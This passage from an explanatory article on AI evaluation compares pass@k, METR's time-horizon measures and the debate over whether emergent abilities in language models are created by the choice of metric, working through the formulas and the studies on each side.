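Yang's work also weakens some of the original evidence. On a new set of 1,000 problems, four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used fell behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts. For three of the four, the deficit could be due to chance. The fourth model's deficit was barely statistically significant, and would not have been after a correction for the number of models tested.

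The maximum reply length can also decide the winner, because an attempt that runs out of space counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), DeepScaleR ran out of space on 12% of its attempts and its base model on 31%. DeepScaleR stayed ahead up to 64 attempts, the most Yang measured at that limit. With 32,000 tokens, the base model rarely ran out of space and overtook DeepScaleR after about 15 attempts.

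To see what happens with very many attempts, Yang trained several versions of another small model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. At one attempt, a version trained with GRPO beat the base model by 23 points, and one trained on worked solutions beat it by 12. At 4,096 attempts, the version trained on worked solutions was in the lead, solving 24 more problems than the base model, while the GRPO version solved 17 fewer. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, although the reversal was statistically clear for only one.

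Other research shows that the pattern depends on the task and the training:

- On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a substantial lead up to 64 attempts, which then narrowed towards 256.
- On one group of tasks that involve using tools, the order was the opposite of the usual one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the base model led by 0.363 to 0.335 at one attempt, but the trained model led by 0.81 to 0.77 at 64.
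- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary training with a curriculum, which takes the difficulty of the problems into account. On AIME 2024, ordinary training led by 10.0% to 6.7% at one attempt, and the curriculum led by 50.0% to 46.7% at 256. Each lead is a single problem out of 30.

As of late 2026, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Reinforcement learning can make a model lose a few percent of the problems it could once solve with many attempts, but this doesn't always happen and can be avoided. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, so it may not apply to the leading ones.

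### How a flat curve changes the winner

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, introduced another way to measure reliability, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half of the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

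To calculate these horizons, METR gives a model about 230 tasks, which would take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, then fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a steepness of 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a steepness of 0.5 it is only a sixteenth. A model with a flatter curve can therefore have the longer 50% horizon and the shorter 80% one.

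This happened in METR's results in late 2025. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives that model's 50% horizon. The other figures come from METR's December statement on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 42 min |
| Interval for the 50% horizon | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
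| 80% horizon | 27 min | 32 min |

These horizons imply a steepness of about 0.58 for Opus and 0.85 for Codex-Max. Putting those values into the formula gives each model's expected success rate on tasks of any length.

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

The curves cross at about 46 minutes, where both models should succeed about 75% of the time. Codex-Max has the longer horizon if the required reliability is higher than that, and Opus does if it is lower.

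METR attributed the flatter curve to Opus doing relatively well on longer tasks. A commenter on the statement pointed out that Opus had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The fitted curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it can't match that rise and comes out flatter.

The evidence for a real reversal is weak, because the two intervals overlap widely and the 80% horizons differ by only five minutes. The evidence is also weak for an earlier pair, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. *tdko's shortform* reports that Grok 4 had the longer 50% horizon (1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3), while o3 shared the longest 80% horizon at the time, 20 minutes. The intervals for their 50% horizons, 48 to 235 minutes for Grok 4 and 48 to 165 minutes for o3, overlap almost completely.

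### Does the order hold up?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. It did not re-estimate Codex-Max and listed only 50% horizons, so it can't confirm the reversal. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all of its curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

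The differences in steepness that created the reversal may be mostly noise. METR tried other ways of fitting the curves and got the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit by giving every model the same steepness. With a shared steepness, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons give the same ranking.

A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Ranking models by 50% horizon would therefore put the real Opus 4.6 above a hypothetical model that did at least as well on every task.

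The strongest models are even harder to rank. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The leading models have improved since then, so many of their 50% horizons probably exceed 16 hours. Their 80% horizons are shorter and easier to measure, but they depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternative curves changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5.

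### When can a model afford to fail?

Pass@k is a useful measure when a reliable check can pick out a correct attempt, such as tests that catch every faulty version of a program, and when failed attempts use few resources and do no harm. Without such a check, a user who picks one of the k attempts at random will succeed only as often as with a single attempt, however high pass@k is. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to explore the limits of what a model can solve, and say that they did not intend it to measure practical usefulness.

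The all-attempts measure is better for work that nobody will check, such as an agent that processes payments every night. If each of ten payments has a 99% chance of going through correctly, all ten will do so about 90% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, all ten will do so about 11% of the time. An 80% horizon therefore suits this work better than a 50% horizon, but it still allows one failure in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because doing so would require many more very short tasks and the result would depend even more on how the curve was fitted.

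A time horizon also doesn't show whether trying again would help. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can check the results reliably and has time for several attempts could get up to two thirds of those tasks done, while a user who needs the model to succeed every time could rely on it for only about a third.

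## Are emergent abilities created by the metric?

A metric can make steady progress look sudden without changing how models rank. Researchers have debated since 2023 how far this explains the "emergent abilities" of language models.

### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict this rise. Size usually means the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

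The first well-known example was arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested models of several sizes on ten kinds of problems, with 2,000 problems of each kind, and counted only exactly correct answers. On four-digit addition, the largest model got about 25% right and the second largest got less than 10%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collected three cases in which performance rose abruptly.

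| Test | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 topics), DeepMind's Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs, Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Such a rise can mislead experts, as it did on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, beat guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters.

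Many more examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by hand according to how scores changed with model size. They acknowledge that what counts as "near-random" is partly subjective, so they labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU topics, some other tasks, and several ways of prompting that help only large models.

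Ganguli and colleagues saw these jumps as a safety problem. If a harmful ability can appear as suddenly as addition did, testing smaller models may give developers no warning of it.

### Early doubts about the metric

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the BIG-Bench paper had already noted in 2022 that accuracy on a task can jump while the cross-entropy loss does not, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. This loss is the log score from the section on forecasts, applied to the probability the model gave the correct answer. It can improve while the model's top answer is still wrong.

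*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported similar evidence two years earlier. The loss on correct answers to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as models grew. The researchers also asked models who the first and second presidents of the United States were. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss improved smoothly through all these stages, but an observer who saw only the top answers would have noticed a sudden change.

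Wei and colleagues tested Google's LaMDA models on six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved with model size even over the range where the usual scores stayed near chance. They wrote that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because they also found jumps in multiple-choice tests and under metrics that give partial credit.

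### From a smooth loss to a sudden rise

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this suspicion into a simple model. It starts from the observation that the average loss per token often falls smoothly as a model grows. For illustration, they assume a power law,

loss = (N/c)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Every tenfold increase in size then cuts the loss by the same proportion.

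Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting a token right is

p = e^(−loss),

which also rises smoothly. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the model's errors on different tokens are independent. Exact match requires every token to be right, so

exact match ≈ pᴸ,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is

errors ≈ L(1 − p).

The table applies these formulas to three models of increasing size.

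| Loss per token | p | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected errors, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.08% |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% |

With five tokens, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 removes one expected error each time, but raises exact match by 14 points and then by 42. Near p = 0.5, one more percentage point of p adds about 0.3 points to exact match. Near p = 0.9, it adds about 3.3, because many answers have only one wrong token.

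The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, the first two models both appear to have no ability. A fourth model with p = 0.99 would score 82% on exact match, compared with 12% at p = 0.9. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of reasoning steps, where the final answer is right only if every step is. The success rate rises later and more sharply for longer chains.

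Exact match changes smoothly in this model. Its negative logarithm is L times the loss, so a graph of that logarithm would be as smooth as the loss. The exact-match curve looks abrupt because the first improvements are too small to see on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%.

Running the formula backwards on GPT-3's published scores for three-digit addition gives a rough estimate of the share of digits it got right. Many of the answers have four digits. If they all did, and each digit were one token, the exact match scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting under 32%, about 53% and about 95% of digits right. That is still a large improvement, but it no longer looks like an ability appearing from nothing. Nobody measured these digit rates directly, so they are only what the formula implies.

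### Are the errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but that the formula still reproduces the general shape of the published results. Depending on how the assumption fails, exact-match scores can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

Errors may cluster in the same answers. A model that gets 70% of digits right could get 70% of its answers perfect and every digit of the others wrong. Its exact match would then be 70% for answers of any length, not the 17% that the formula gives for five digits, and the metric would not distort progress.

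Errors can also concentrate on the hardest digits. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) tested two small models on multiplication. They got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the middle. Suppose a model has success rates of 95%, 10%, 10% and 95% on the four digits of an answer. It gets 52.5% of digits right, so the formula predicts an exact match score of 7.6%. If the errors are independent, the true score is 0.9%, and almost all improvement has to come from the two middle digits.

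*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested more recent models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) with about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. A formula like pᴸ did not fit the results well, and the paper's analysis suggests that errors on different tokens are correlated. The paper's own formula, in which accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls as tasks get longer, usually fitted much better. The experiments varied task length rather than model size, and the models reasoned before answering, so the results do not directly test the explanation of GPT-3's jumps. But they are a good reason not to use pᴸ to forecast how a current model will perform.

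The formula for expected errors, L(1 − p), is safer because it is correct for any pattern of errors, as long as p is the average success rate over the L tokens and the model writes an answer of the right length.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four models related to GPT-3 that were publicly available in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, with two worked examples in each prompt, and stored the outputs.

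Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on problems with four- or five-digit answers. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct the answer. Under this metric, performance improved smoothly with model size. Answer length also affected both scores roughly as the formulas predict. Each extra digit added a similar amount to the edit distance and multiplied exact-match accuracy by a similar fraction.

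Because both curves score the same outputs, the difference between them can only come from the metric. It is less certain how smooth the underlying progress was. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the four models did not include the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which Ganguli and colleagues used to locate the jump in addition performance. With only four points, a curve can look smooth even if performance changed abruptly between two of them.

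Gaps between model sizes can also make a gradual rise look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as a separate cause of apparent emergence. On MMLU, for example, Gopher's score leapt between the 7.1-billion-parameter model and the 280-billion-parameter model, which is 39 times as large. Nobody trained the models in between, so we can't tell from the published scores whether the rise was sudden.

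### When a score of zero means too few questions

A model that sometimes succeeds may score zero on a small test. If it solves each problem with probability a, the chance that it solves none of n problems is (1 − a)ⁿ.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 0 on 32 problems | On 100 problems | On 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 14% |
| 0.001% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 98% |

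Suppose three models have true success rates of 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. Each is a hundred times better than the one before, but on a test with 100 problems the first two will probably both score zero, and the third will seem to have gained the ability suddenly. Exact match makes this problem worse because even a moderate p produces a tiny success rate. In the 20-token example, a model that gets 70% of tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in 1,250 attempts.

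Schaeffer and colleagues therefore generated more arithmetic problems and again scored them by exact match. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size when plotted on a logarithmic scale. This part of their argument does not depend on replacing exact match with a more lenient metric.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, increased the number of attempts per problem instead. In their method, PassUntil, the model keeps answering a problem until a fixed number of answers, usually one or two, are correct. If the model needs K attempts to get r right, its estimated success rate is r/K. If the model had not succeeded after about 100,000 attempts, they stopped.

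They trained two series of models with between 0.03 billion and 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. If every token in the answer follows the same power law, the success rate should be

e^(−kN^(−a)),

where k and a are positive constants. This is the formula for pᴸ in another form. The constants can be estimated from small models and used to predict the score of a larger one. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues' prediction on a programming test was within 0.05% of the actual result.

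With so many attempts, a model can succeed by lucky guessing, as with pass@k. One task was to name a film from a row of emojis, so the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", that a model could easily produce by accident. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and small improvements are hard to distinguish from noise.

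It is debatable whether a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has the ability, and no user would say it can write the program. But its score isn't truly flat, and part of the original claim was that what larger models will do can't be predicted from smaller ones. Hu and colleagues accept this explanation based on test size but reject the idea that switching to another metric explains emergence away.

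### Which metrics show jumps in BIG-Bench?

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at published results on BIG-Bench. Jumps that reflect real changes in the models should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps created by the metric should appear mostly under harsh ones.

To find possible jumps automatically, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. The result is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest one does. If five models score 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 50%, the typical change is 1 point and the result is 50. If the scores rise evenly from 0% to 50%, the typical change is 12.5 points and the result is 4.

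Of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks, at most five showed possible emergence on this measure. Noise can also produce a high value, so the researchers also checked Wei's hand-labelled list. In that list, emergent abilities appeared under only four of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because exact match and multiple choice grade are natural choices for many tasks. They would account for a large share of the jumps even if the metric had nothing to do with them. A fair test would compare how often jumps appear under each metric with how often tasks use that metric. The stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and most of the other metrics showed no jumps.

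Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families of models. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put it at about a million). Someone who searches that many curves will find some that look abrupt.

The formula pᴸ cannot explain jumps in multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option. There, multiple choice grade depends only on which option has the highest probability. Suppose four models of increasing size give the correct one of two options these probabilities:

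| Probability of correct option | Multiple choice grade | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |

The grade jumps from 0 to 1 between the second and third models, although that is the smallest of the three improvements in probability. A whole test will show such a jump only if many questions cross the 50% line at about the same model size. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, they will cross it at different sizes and the average grade will rise more gradually.

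Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA's outputs on tasks where it had shown a jump under multiple choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. They chose LaMDA because its outputs were public. But 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list are attributed to PaLM, whose outputs were private at the time, so the researchers could not rescore most of the claimed cases.

### Partial credit can be harsh too

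Wei and colleagues found jumps in text-generation tasks even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that these two metrics also respond sharply to small changes in accuracy. In their simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token caused a large drop in both scores.

BLEU compares an answer with a reference text by counting matching words and matching runs of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. A run matches only if every word in it is right. If each word is right with probability p, errors are independent and we ignore accidental matches, the match rates are p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.9, BLEU rises from about 18% to 41% and 77%. The curve gets steeper as p rises, but much less so than the curve for exact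 match on five tokens.

BLEU penalizes very short answers much more heavily. A three-word answer that matches the reference exactly can still score 0, because it contains no four-word sequence and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The metric could therefore still be the cause of a jump in BLEU scores, but for answers of ordinary length, BLEU's curvature alone would be a weak explanation for a sharp jump.

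### Creating jumps in image models

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce emergent abilities on purpose. They chose image models because they knew of no claims that such models gain abilities suddenly.

The researchers first trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts a photograph as reconstructed only if its error is below a cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

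They did much the same with networks that recognise handwriting. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size. When a network got credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly, scores stayed low and then rose steeply. The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If three networks recognise 60%, 80% and 95% of characters, they get about 8%, 33% and 77% of groups of five completely right.

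This experiment shows that a metric can create the appearance of emergence without any sudden change in the models. It can't show that the published jumps in language models arose this way, because the researchers who reported them did not choose their metrics to produce a jump. Exact match, for example, is the usual way to mark an addition problem.

### Same ranking, different trend

Under the pᴸ formula, exact match and edit distance always rank models in the same order, because each model has a single success rate per token, and a higher rate means both more perfect answers and fewer expected errors. The two metrics differ only in how evenly they spread the improvement across model sizes. The reversal in the example with three sums was possible because the two models distributed their errors differently, which the formula does not allow. On a small test, exact match can also hide part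 of the ranking by giving zero to several models that differ greatly.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew more cautious conclusions over time. In their preprint of May 2023, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they said only that it may be responsible for some of the emergent abilities that others had claimed. In both versions, they stated that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

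The public message was much stronger. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The article concluded that people need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence.

That does not follow from the experiments. If a harmful task requires 20 correct steps in a row, going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step raises the chance of completing it from 12% to 82%. The improvement per step is gradual, but the danger depends on whether the model completes the task. Developers could predict the rise only if they knew which task to watch and measured its steps in smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or very large tests if the forecast must use exact match.

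The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* agrees that the metric explains some of the reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics.

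## What remains of emergence when the metric is continuous?

A continuous metric turns some sudden jumps into gradual improvement, but that does not settle whether anyone could have predicted the jumps or whether something inside the models changed abruptly. Since 2023, researchers have found some jumps that remain under a continuous metric, and some smooth scores that are still hard to forecast.

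### Is the smooth metric the one people need?

For many tasks, an answer is useful only if it is exactly right. Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, written the year after his paper on emergence, gives the example of 15 + 23. The answer is 38, and any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary.

Wei's more important objection is about prediction. The critics already knew where the jump in arithmetic was when they rescored the task with edit distance. A smooth metric makes the jump predictable only if someone can extrapolate that metric from small models to a larger one and then convert the result into an exact-match score. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this works. In his own 2022 paper, the improving loss did not show when the usual scores would rise.

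The conversion is difficult because exact match magnifies small errors in the forecast. If a model gets 95% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it gets 36% of 20-token answers fully right. A forecast of 93% or 97% token accuracy, two points off, would give 23% or 54%. PassUntil, the method of repeated attempts described in the previous section, avoids the conversion by measuring the tiny success rates of small models directly.

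Wei also points out that a continuous metric doesn't always produce a smooth curve. When Google's models converted English text into phonetic symbols, even the loss had a sharp bend at one model size. He accepts that any curve might look smooth if developers trained models of every size in between, but they don't, and the scores on the flat part of a curve still wouldn't show where the rise begins. Developers could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute, but other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

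### A turning point at a loss of 2.2

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for jumps by comparing models' test scores with their pre-training loss. This loss is the average log score for predicting each next token in the training text, and it falls as a model trains longer.

The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saving a copy for testing about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each.

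On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. The turning point was about the same for all three long-trained models. The 28 models with less training stayed near chance on these four tests.

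Du and colleagues tested whether the turning point came from using accuracy as the metric by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. These were the probability the model gave to the correct option and a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. With both metrics, the turning point appeared at the same loss as it did with accuracy.

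The Brier score had in fact improved before the turning point, but it was still no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving every option 25%. Lower confidence alone can produce such an improvement. Consider a model that always gives option A 70% and the others 10% each, on a test where each letter is correct equally often. Its Brier score is

0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 1.32 = 1.02.

If the model switches to assigning 25% to every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average probability it assigns to the correct option is 25% both before and after the switch.

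This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy did not create the turning points on the two exams. The mathematics results are weaker evidence, because the researchers scored those tests only by exact match. Part of the rise on MMLU may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, but a reading test called RACE has a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier, since the model only has to answer questions about a passage it is given.

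The scores rose gradually after the turning point, so the curves bend there without a jump.

### What changes when loss replaces size?

Model size is a poor guide to ability, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a large one. LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore require only a low enough loss.

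For a fixed amount of training text, the loss typically follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are positive constants and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. If an ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a size of

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

If loss falls smoothly as models get larger, and an ability appears only once loss falls to a fixed threshold η, then the ability appears at a particular model size. Models trained on more text reach η at a smaller size, so the size at which the ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability.

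Changing the horizontal axis can make a rise look gentler or steeper, but it can't remove a flat stretch at chance level. Scores that stay at 25% while the loss falls to 2.2 are flat on any axis that keeps the models in the same order.

The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how it is split into tokens. The researchers found the threshold by looking at models on both sides of it, so it would not have helped anyone forecast the rise. Du and colleagues now call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Taken literally, that definition would include abilities that improve slowly and predictably from zero.

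*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a study in which the link between loss and ability held across model sizes, architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same.

### Wrong options make accuracy hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows limits to what a continuous metric can achieve. All three researchers who wrote the 2023 mirage paper worked on this follow-up. The team tested five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed the compute used to train the model. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always goes with a better score.

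They then followed the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into accuracy. The table shows the results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Score for each question | How it is calculated | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability that the model writes the correct option | About 90% |
| Raw probability | The same without the logarithm | About 90% |
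| Share of probability | Raw probability divided by the total for all listed options | About 40% |
| Brier score | Squared differences between these shares and the truth | About 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

Removing the logarithm doesn't change the correlations here, because they are rank correlations and the scores stay in the same order. They drop sharply in the next step, when the calculation includes the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score lowers them only a little more. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

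A made-up question with two options shows why.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the correct option | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Raw probability of the wrong option | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Correct option's share | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the correct option doubles each time, but accuracy and the Brier score both get worse before they get better. Someone who extrapolated only the first row would not predict the initial decline.

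Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't simply cancel out over a test, because their effect depends on whether a wrong option is close to overtaking the correct one. A good forecast of accuracy might therefore need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Such trends may exist, since the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But when the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude.

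A model's average score may be easier to predict than its results on single questions, where the correlation is weak. The paper cites work by Gadre and others, which found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of benchmarks. Useful forecasts are therefore probably possible for a model's overall performance, but perhaps not for one dangerous skill.

### When easy and hard questions cancel out

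An average can also stay flat because scores rise on some questions and fall on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including all 14,042 questions of MMLU. They scored each answer by the squared difference between 100% and the correct option's share of the probability, and sorted the questions by difficulty.

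On hard questions, models got worse with more compute before they got better. On easy ones, they improved, got worse and then improved again. At first, these trends roughly offset each other, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve again.

One hard question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy" and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". The option they favoured would be right if the question asked which way heat does flow. A somewhat better model may do worse because it follows the familiar fact more strongly, and performance may improve only when a larger model also accounts for the negation.

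Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo defined difficulty. They counted a question as hard if the models below the jump had scored badly on it. If the smallest of these models gave every option about 25%, and the middle-sized ones guessed confidently but no better than chance, sorting by score would put the lucky guesses in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group. Between the smallest and middle-sized models, scores would then rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, even though no model had learned anything. One of the "easiest" questions asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would call easy. However, the sorting can't readily explain why scores on easy questions later fell.

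The researchers also used the pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump. They then averaged the two forecasts and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. It also captured the acceleration on an arithmetic test better than the standard method.

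Wu and Lo located the jump by looking at all the results, and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing how the two groups behaved, so this was not a forecast made in advance. It is still a useful reply to Wei, because it suggests that small models' answers can contain information about a coming jump that their average score does not show. With Wu and Lo's continuous metric, progress on a test of Persian questions became smooth, but MMLU and arithmetic still showed a sharp rise.

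### Sudden learning under a smooth loss curve

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. If a model learned a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at a different time, the loss would fall in a thousand tiny steps and look smooth.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps by splitting up the loss of small models during training, first by token and then by direction of change in the model's parameters. A token's loss may fall for several reasons at once, and the second split can separate them. The researchers then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

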